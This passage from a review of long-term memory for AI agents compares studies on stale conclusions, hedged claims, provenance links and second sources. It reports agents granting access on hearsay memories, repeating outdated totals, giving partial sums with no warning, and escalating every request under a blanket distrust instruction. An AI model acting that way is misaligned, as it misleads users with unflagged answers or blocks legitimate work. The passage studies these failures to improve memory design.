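4. The user tells the model that the pens subtotal is wrong and asks for the corrected total, without supplying it.

The reclaim rate is the probability that the model now gives the right answer:

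reclaim rate = P(correct answer | earlier error, memory, correction).

Kwon compared memories under the same character limit. One kept only the conclusion, such as "You concluded the total before tax was $55." Another kept the quantities and prices but not the total. A third kept the conclusion and added irrelevant text to make it at least as long as the second.

When the memory held only the conclusion, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 never found the correct total, and the extra text made no difference. When it held the inputs, Llama found the total 99% of the time and Grok every time. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, also went from 0% to 100%. When the memory had room for both the inputs and the conclusion, keeping only the inputs had no consistent advantage.

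The zero isn't surprising, as Kwon acknowledges, because nobody can calculate $46 from $55 alone. It is more informative to look at what the models did instead and compare it with what they did when their memory was empty. The table covers 96 runs per model for each memory. The last column comes from a version in which the model could not decline to fill in a number.

| Model | Wrong answer, conclusion kept | Wrong answer, empty memory | Repeated the old total when it had to give a number |
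|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 54% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek chat | 86% | 3% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 81% |

In the ordinary version, the Claude and OpenAI models always declined to answer when they lacked the inputs. The other four models gave more wrong answers when their memory held the old conclusion than when it was empty. Grok's wrong answers were always the old total, but more than half of DeepSeek's and Qwen's were new wrong numbers, so those two models weren't simply copying the old total.

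The mandatory field removed most of the difference between cautious and careless models. Claude Sonnet returned the old total every time, although it still refused to invent a number in half of the runs with an empty memory. This matters because agents often pass answers to tools through required fields. When Kwon used a field that accepted "INSUFFICIENT", the Claude and OpenAI models declined again.

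Kwon found the same pattern in a customer-service test where the model had to act even though its memory no longer contained the details of a product exchange. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 always transferred the case to a person when they could. When they couldn't, GPT-5.4 made the wrong exchange in 79% of runs and Opus in 4%. The test used only 12 cases, so these percentages are rough.

Kwon's conclusion that such a memory is "worse than an empty one" holds only when the exact answer matters. A total of $55 is about 20% too high, but someone making a rough budget might prefer it to no figure.

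For this kind of problem, the results also go against Harman's advice that people may keep a conclusion and forget the reasons for it. Kwon recommends keeping the inputs and dropping the conclusion if there isn't room for both. Llama did slightly worse with both (95%) than with the inputs alone (100%), apparently because the old total still influenced its answers.

Keeping the inputs works only if all of them fit. When some items were missing, Claude Opus added up the rest and gave the result without a warning in all 96 runs. A short label stating how many of the original items remained reduced this to two runs.

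The memory also has to keep the right inputs. In another test, a small model summarised conversations of about 25 turns in which a dollar amount depended on an easily overlooked rule, such as an exemption. With ordinary summaries, the reclaim rate fell from 46% to zero as the space for them shrank. When the model was told to keep whatever someone would need to recompute the answer, the rate was 56% to 82%.

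An agent can recalculate a shopping total if its memory contains the quantities and prices, but it can't work out the contract's renewal date that way. If the memory contains "Priya said March" and Priya withdraws the remark, the agent has to open the contract or ask someone who has. A record of the source can show that the date needs checking and whom to ask, but it can't supply a new date.

Kwon's test with a public collection of booking conversations falls between the two. The memory kept the customer's request, such as a table at 12:45, instead of a wrong confirmation. When the customer had given an exact time, the models recovered it in at least 96% of runs. But customers decide when they want a table, while a manager's statement doesn't determine when a contract renews. Even the $46 total depends on testimony, since someone had to report the prices, and redoing the sum won't reveal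 a wrong price.

### Storing verdicts with what they rest on

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, from October 2026, applies Doyle's idea to claims that an agent can only check again. Its agents publish software and other products that must first pass verification. A library might pass because the model it uses passed, and the model might have passed because its signing key was valid. If someone later revokes the key, the library no longer passes, but the announcement of the revocation mentions only the key.

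Doyle's system doesn't know what its nodes mean, so another program has to supply the reasons. In an agent's conversations, nobody does this. The paper's memory system, Tether, therefore has the language model that writes the notes extract the reasons too. It works in three steps:

1. When the model saves the result of a check, it also lists the exact versions of other items on which that result depends.
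2. Before the agent reads its notes, the software follows these links through the whole store, including entries that the agent won't see.
3. If anything that a result depends on has failed or has a newer version, the software shows the result as unsettled, and the agent can check again.

An unsettled result is like one of Doyle's "out" nodes. The software doesn't mark it as failed, because the item may still pass.

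The researchers tested Tether in 60 simulated histories, using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna to write the notes and act on them. The table shows how often agents published an item when something it depended on had failed, and how many checks they made per item across the whole test.

| Memory | Published despite an earlier failure | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
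| Separate facts without links | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, with every earlier pass withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

A-Mem links related notes, and Graphiti stores facts as a network. Agents using them made fewer errors than those using mem0, mostly because they checked more often. Tether's agents made 37% fewer checks than agents that checked everything.

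Gärdenfors was right that forgetting reasons does no harm while the reasons hold. Before any failure, agents with separate facts made few checks and published nothing they shouldn't have. After a failure, they published 55% of the bad items one step from the failure and 71% of those at least three steps from it. Every note about those items had been accurate when the model wrote it.

A simpler method withdrew a result if its item appeared in the same stored fact as the failed one. This caught nearly all the errors one step away but missed about half of those further away. Adding "from Priya" to the renewal date has the same limitation, because it helps the agent find that note but not the deadline calculated from it.

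Recording reasons added little overhead. The links took up 11% of Tether's store and increased the text that the writing model processed or produced by 21%. Following them took less than a tenth of a millisecond per request. The agent never saw the links, so they took up no space in its context window. When the researchers gave the agent the records behind each result and let it work out what had failed, it made more errors (2.6%) and processed 55% more text. Tether's design is a good answer to Harman's worry about clutter, since software can use the reasons without putting them in front of the model.

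Tether is much less reliable when the model doesn't see a result and its reasons together. In the main test, users stated the dependencies in the same message where they asked for the check. In a smaller test with 20 histories, some of the dependencies came in a different session.

| When the user stated the dependencies | Links recorded | Published despite an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the check | 100% | 0.6% |
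| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% |

Agents wrongly published one of 370 items when Tether had recorded every link behind the item, and 40 of 81 when at least one link was missing. Weaker writing models also missed more links and failures. With one of them, agents using Tether published 30% of the bad items.

The users in these simulated histories state every dependency outright, but office conversations are usually less explicit. The manager's "Priya mentioned it" connects the date to Priya, but nobody would tell the agent that its letter deadline depends on her. The agent would have to record that link in January, when it calculates the deadline. Even then, it could trace the deadline back to Priya only if the November note still named her.

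## How can an agent's memory keep its sources, and does it help?

Developers can help an agent keep the source of a claim by changing how the model words a note, storing claims and evidence as separate records, or linking each note to the original message. They can also leave the note as it is and have the agent check another source before it acts. The table shows each remedy applied to the renewal date.

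| Remedy | What the agent's memory would hold |
|---|---|
| Careful wording | The user thinks, from something Priya mentioned, that the supplier contract renews in March. |
| Typed record | Claim: the supplier contract renews in March. Evidence: the manager's message, word for word. |
| Provenance pointer | The supplier contract renews in March (log 17, message 4). |
| Second source | The supplier contract renews in March. Check the contract in the shared folder before acting. |

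### Keeping the doubt in the sentence

Kwon tested whether a better extraction prompt could preserve expressions of doubt. The ordinary prompt asked a model for "durable facts" that a later agent could rely on. That wording may encourage the model to drop "I think", because doubtful remarks aren't reliable. The revised prompt told the model to keep any sign that a claim was hedged, casual, attributed or unverified, and to "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact".

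When the agent had only hearsay about Alice's clearance, the revised prompt cut wrongful grants from 45% to 10% and raised escalations to a person from 35% to 70%. Both rates changed by 35 percentage points, so the improvement came from escalating more requests, which would have given that person twice as many to decide. When the agent had confident statements from a proper authority, it made no wrongful grants and escalated nothing, so the prompt didn't make every memory sound doubtful.

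The test was small, and the model still removed the doubt from some messages. The prompt also covered only users' messages, and Kwon didn't test a version that would add a missing warning to a tool result such as the forum post.

A model could follow the revised prompt by writing "reportedly", but most of the access agents treated claims with that word as if they had no hedge. Kwon therefore recommends rewriting the whole claim to make it tentative.

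### Warning labels and instructions to distrust

A developer could instead leave the stored facts unchanged and attach a warning. Kwon tried a mild label that marked the memory as unverified, and a strong instruction that told the agent not to trust the memory and to escalate any decision that depended on it.

Without a warning, all five models wrongly granted 77% of requests when the memory was false and escalated none when it was correct. The table shows the results with the mild label.

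| Model | Wrongful grants, false memory | Needless escalations, correct memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 0% |

The models that responded most to the label on false memories also escalated the most requests when the memory was correct. This is unsurprising, because Kwon attached the same label to both. A label can help an agent tell correct memories from false ones only if the software attaches it selectively, which requires some information about the source.

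The strong instruction eliminated wrongful grants in the access task. But it also made every model escalate every request even when the memory was correct, which made the memory useless. Such an instruction could still help in an emergency, such as after a company discovers that part of its memory store is wrong.

The mild label's effect also depended on the text beside it. When mem0 had written the false memory, Claude Sonnet made wrongful grants most often of the five models (52%) and Llama least often (28%), almost the reverse of their order in the table. When the memory was the user's original message, with the same label, the rate was at most 6% in every model except Qwen, where it was 72%.

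Kwon's explanation is that a model can easily ignore a label beside a confident sentence, but can't easily ignore a doubt stated in the claim itself. The results only partly support this. In one budget test, GPT-4o mini wrongly approved 66% of expenses with or without a label stating that nobody had reconciled the figure. In another, a very similar statement reduced its errors to zero. A developer would therefore have to test a label with the model and task it will be used for.

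Labels may help even less when the agent calculates with a stored number. In a test where a wrong subtotal fed into a running total, the mild label made no difference, and all five later totals were wrong. The models were only adding up figures and had no decision they could escalate.

### Separating evidence from claims

Software can also store a claim and its evidence as different kinds of record. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, describe a system called MEMIR, which applies the source monitoring framework from psychology to an agent's memory. It divides memory into

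- evidence, which is the original conversation, word for word,
- cues, which are names, times and events that help the software find things, and
- claims, which are standalone statements and the only records that can serve as facts in an answer.

Each cue or claim x must have support from at least one original passage. If S is the set of stored passages and sup(x) is the set that supports x, the rule is

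∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S.

A claim therefore can't support another claim, which prevents the circular support that Doyle's system also ruled out. But if the agent mentions its letter deadline in conversation, its own message could become a passage that supports a new claim.

To answer a question, the system works as follows:

1. It searches the passages, cues and claims for matches in wording or meaning.
2. It replaces each matching passage or cue with the claims linked to it, and discards any match that has no claim.
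3. It groups each claim with its evidence, ranks the groups, and has a language model choose a few of them.
4. The answering model receives the chosen claims with their evidence and dates, and an instruction to reply "insufficient evidence" if they don't answer the question.

In one example, the store contained a plan for 3 PM and a later change to 4 PM. The system found both, presented the change as direct evidence, and kept the earlier plan only for contrast.

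Jin and colleagues compared MEMIR with other memory systems on LoCoMo and on BEAM-100K, which has 400 questions about 20 much longer conversations. A language model judged the answers and gave the scores in the table. The system used GPT-4.1 mini in both tests.

| Questions | MEMIR | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, one fact | 89.5 | 87.4 |
| LoCoMo, several facts combined | 70.2 | 74.8 |
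| LoCoMo, dates and order | 84.6 | 80.7 |
| LoCoMo, open-domain | 61.9 | 60.4 |
| BEAM-100K, average | 48.3 | 40.7 |
| BEAM-100K, contradictions | 32.3 | 20.6 |
| BEAM-100K, no answer available | 37.5 | 25.0 |

MEMIR did worse than the best rival on questions that combine several facts, and again with the larger GPT-4.1 (71.7 against 75.2). Jin and colleagues attribute this to the answering model, which still has to reason across the claims it receives. The gains on BEAM-100K are larger, but some come from only a few questions. If its 400 questions are divided evenly among ten categories, each category has 40, and MEMIR's lead on questions with no available answer comes from about five questions.

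These scores don't show how much the links to evidence helped, because no tested version kept the claims and removed only their evidence. The researchers tested versions without claims, without cues, without the step that replaces matches with claims, and without the grouping. They acknowledge that writing so many kinds of record takes extra computation, but don't measure how much.

MEMIR's own instructions tell the model to remove attribution from the claims by avoiding statements mainly about someone having "said", "asked" or "shared" something, and to "write the underlying fact instead". The manager's message could therefore become "The supplier contract renews in March", the same plain sentence that causes trouble in an ordinary store. But in MEMIR the answering model also receives the original message, which includes "I think" and Priya's name. A developer who passed on only the claims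 to save space would lose both.

Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, sort memories differently. Their system, Hindsight, has four stores, which they call networks.

| Network | What it holds | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| World | Facts about the outside world | Alice works at Google |
| Experience | What the agent itself has done | It recommended Yosemite to Alice |
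| Opinion | The agent's judgements, with a confidence score | Python is better for data science (0.85) |
| Observation | Summaries about a person or thing | Alice is a software engineer at Google |

The networks are meant to separate what an agent knows from what it believes, but they don't distinguish observation from testimony. In the example about Alice's employer, the agent might have heard the fact from Alice or from a colleague who was guessing, or read it in Google's staff directory. All three versions would go into the world network, because none is the agent's own judgement.

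Only opinions have a confidence score, so the agent could record how sure it is of its opinion about a programming language but not how sure it is of a contract's renewal date. It would store that date as a world fact, even though the date came from a secondhand remark.

Hindsight records each new fact with fields for what happened, when, where, why, and who was involved. It has no separate field for who made the claim. The text can still identify the speaker, because the system generally stores long descriptions rather than short facts. In one example, the stored text records which of two people suggested each name for a party playlist.

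The hedge is more likely to be lost when the system summarises those facts. The prompt for observations gives "John probably likes his job" as a bad example because it is an assumption. A model following that prompt might omit the manager's tentative date, which would be safe, or state it without the hedge.

Repetition can also inflate Hindsight's confidence scores. When a new fact supports an opinion, its confidence c becomes

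c′ = min(c + α, 1),

where α is a fixed step. A fact that weakens the opinion lowers c by α, and one that contradicts it lowers c by 2α. If α is 0.1, an opinion that starts at 0.7 reaches full confidence after three supporting facts. The formula has no term for the source, so the three facts could all come from one person.

Hindsight nevertheless does well on memory tests. On LongMemEval, which has 500 questions about long chat histories with an assistant, it answered 83.6% correctly with a small open model, compared with 39.0% when the same model read the whole history. But Latimer and colleagues didn't test a version without the four networks, so the improvement could come from the system's search, which combines wording, meaning, dates and links between memories.

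Comparisons with other products are less reliable than comparisons within a single experiment, because the paper takes many of those products' scores from other companies' reports. LangMem, for example, scores 62% on LoCoMo's one-fact questions in this paper and 84.5% in the MEMIR paper.

### Links back to the original

An agent can recover details that a rewrite removed by following a provenance pointer. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, built TierMem, which does this only when necessary. It keeps short summaries, each linked to the unedited pages of conversation behind it. When a question arrives, the system retrieves some summaries, and a small language model judges whether they are enough to answer it. If not, the system opens the linked pages. If it still needs more information, it searches the other pages for up to three rounds.

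The researchers trained the small model on examples where they knew whether the summaries were enough. They then rewarded it for correct answers and penalised it for opening pages, with an extra penalty when the summaries would have been enough. The table compares TierMem with versions that used only one kind of memory. The token counts are averages per question of the text read, including what the small model reads.

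| Memory used | LoCoMo correct | Tokens | Time | LongMemEval correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 s | 67.8% | 380 |
| Summaries, with originals when needed | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 s | 75.2% | 4,895 |
| Originals always | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 s | 80.8% | 7,298 |

TierMem got most of the benefit of reading the originals on LoCoMo, but a little over half of it on LongMemEval. The paper reports that TierMem reduced the text read on LoCoMo by 54%, but this leaves out what the small model reads. The reduction is 46% when that text is included.

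Most of the improvement came from keeping the originals, not from the links. Without links, the system searched all the original pages by keyword and scored 83.6% on LoCoMo, 8.1 points more than with summaries alone. The links added another 1.5 points. They helped more on questions where the system opened the originals, raising accuracy from 77.5% to 81.7%.

TierMem may not help much when an uncertain claim has been stored as a plain fact. The small model looks for missing information, such as the title of a book that a summary mentions only as "a fantasy series". But "Contract renews in March" seems to answer when the contract renews, so the system would have little reason to open the November message. The design does count missing attribution as a reason to look further, but in the training examples a summary was labelled as enough whenever it led to a correct answer. This teaches the model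 to accept a plain fact if it is usually right.

The system can also save what it finds in the originals as a new summary. The paper calls this summary "verified", meaning that the finding matches the stored conversation. If the original pages included the agent's web search, "Notice period is 30 days" could pass this check, because the forum post gave that figure.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* tests WikiTrace, which links lessons to the records of past tasks. The tests covered household tasks in a text-based game, science experiments, Minecraft crafting, phone-style apps and customer service. The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and their records. Access to the records raised the cost per task by 17%. With a second model, tested on fewer tasks, adding the records raised the score by 1.8 points over lessons alone.

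The records also reduced the harm from memory. The agent failed 6.5% of the tasks it usually solved without memory when it was given the lessons alone, and 4.5% when it could open the records. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of those tasks, so an agent's results vary a good deal between runs.

In the three game-like environments, agents opened the records in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. They corrected a lesson in about a quarter of those runs. In one case, a lesson from a failed run had wrongly ruled out a crafting method. The agent opened the record of a successful run, saw the method work and used it. An agent with the same lessons but no records followed the lesson and failed.

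Part of WikiTrace's benefit may come from its instructions instead of its records. Its agents were prompted to check their lessons, but the agents given only lessons were not. In runs where WikiTrace's agents opened no records, they still did better than the agents with only lessons, by 0.6 to 12.4 points depending on the tasks. They reported using fewer lessons in those runs, so the prompt may have made them more selective.

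A WikiTrace record is also stronger evidence than the manager's message. It contains the agent's actions and what happened next, so it can directly contradict a bad lesson about how a game works. A link from the renewal date leads only to the manager's tentative remark, so the agent would still have to find the contract.

Zep keeps the original messages too, but an agent that searched only its graph would get the plain facts that Kwon found there.

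### Does rewriting earn its place?

If the originals have to stay in the store anyway, rewriting them may be unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues ran every memory system with the same language model, which makes the results easier to compare. On LoCoMo, the model answered 68.4% of questions correctly with mem0's extracted facts, 75.5% with TierMem's summaries and 87.3% with the original pages. The order was the same on LongMemEval, at 59.6%, 67.8% and 80.8%.

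The main reason was missing detail. The researchers examined 378 LoCoMo questions that were answered incorrectly using the summaries alone. In 41% of these, the summaries didn't contain the answer, and in another 29% they were too general, as when "Sweden" had become "her home country". The version with original pages could also search several times, which may explain some of its advantage.

Originals are also of limited use if the agent has to read all of them. The model in the Hindsight test did so and scored 39.0% on LongMemEval. TierMem's summaries took about 260 tokens per question on LoCoMo, compared with about 7,400 for the original pages, and were enough to answer three quarters of the questions correctly.

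Rewritten notes are therefore useful for finding things quickly. These results give little reason to delete the originals, unless a company must do so for privacy or another reason. For the supplier contract, a short note about March would help the agent find the November conversation, where it could see how much to trust the date.

### Checking a second source

Better wording, types and links all help an agent judge what it has in memory, but for an important decision it may be simpler to check another source. Kwon tested this by giving the access agent a company directory as well as its memory. The memory listed Alice as an admin, while the directory correctly listed her as a viewer. Three models made 30 decisions each and got them all right without escalating any. They also granted legitimate requests when the memory and directory agreed.

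Kwon attributes this result to the directory rather than the prompt's warning about the memory, because agents also followed the directory when the memory was a plain statement. A second source therefore looks far better than a warning label, which either failed to stop wrongful grants or caused needless escalations.

However, the test was easy in one important way, because the prompt described the directory as authoritative and the directory was always right. An agent that ignored its memory completely would also have scored 100%. The result shows that these models can use a reliable source when someone points them to it. It doesn't show whether they can tell which of two sources is more reliable, or what they would do with an outdated directory.

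The quality of the second source matters because an agent that always follows it repeats its errors. If the source is right with probability d, the agent is wrong with probability 1 − d, however good its memory is. In Kwon's test, the second source was always right (d = 1), so such an agent would have made no errors.

A more careful agent would act only when the two agree and otherwise ask a person. It would then

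- act on a wrong answer with probability (1 − m)(1 − d), and
- ask a person with probability m(1 − d) + d(1 − m).

If each source is right 90% of the time and they err independently, the agent acts wrongly in 1% of cases and asks a person in 18%. But if someone filled in the second source from the same remark that produced the memory, the two always agree, so the agent never asks anyone and acts wrongly in 10% of cases. For the renewal date, the signed contract would be a good second source, while a spreadsheet that an employee filled in after talking to Priya would only repeat her claim.

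A second source also has to exist, and the agent has to know where it is. For the contract, a note with the location of the signed copy might be more useful than a carefully worded note about who mentioned March. Checking takes time, though, so it is still worth keeping the doubt in the note so that the agent knows which facts to check.

### Why better scores don't show better judgement

Systems that keep sources score better on memory tests, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models often ignore who made a claim.

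This is largely because LoCoMo and LongMemEval test recall of what people said in a conversation. If the manager said that the contract renews in March, "March" is the correct answer, even if the contract itself gives a different month. An original message helps because it contains names, dates and other details that a summary left out. A model can use those details without considering whether the speaker was reliable.

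In Kwon's test of a verbatim store, the agent received the user's original message about Alice with the "user:" label still in front. Claude Sonnet never wrongly granted access, but the other four models did so 72% of the time, as often as they did with mem0's rewritten version. All five could presumably have answered a question about what the user had said, but only Claude Sonnet treated the message as insufficient grounds for giving Alice access.

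Some tests come closer to measuring judgement. BEAM-100K includes questions about contradictions and questions that the conversation can't answer. MEMIR did better on both than the systems it was compared with, but scored below 40 on each. WikiTrace's scores measure completed tasks, so they are better evidence that access to sources changes what an agent does. But its agents checked what had happened in earlier runs and didn't have to decide whether a person or web page was trustworthy.

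Keeping a source also doesn't show the agent how reliable that source is, and Singh's probabilistic memory needed that information. None of the systems described here records how often a particular person or website has been right. An agent that reads "from Priya" would still have to find out whether she manages the supplier contracts.

Software could make some of these judgements instead of the model. The customer-support agents that Basta and colleagues tested usually followed a rule that only a system message could confirm someone's identity. If memory had a separate field for the type of source, the software could enforce similar rules, such as stopping the agent from sending a cancellation letter when its only source for the renewal date is a remark in conversation. MEMIR restricts which kinds of record can serve as facts, but it accepts a claim from any speaker as long as a passage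 supports it.
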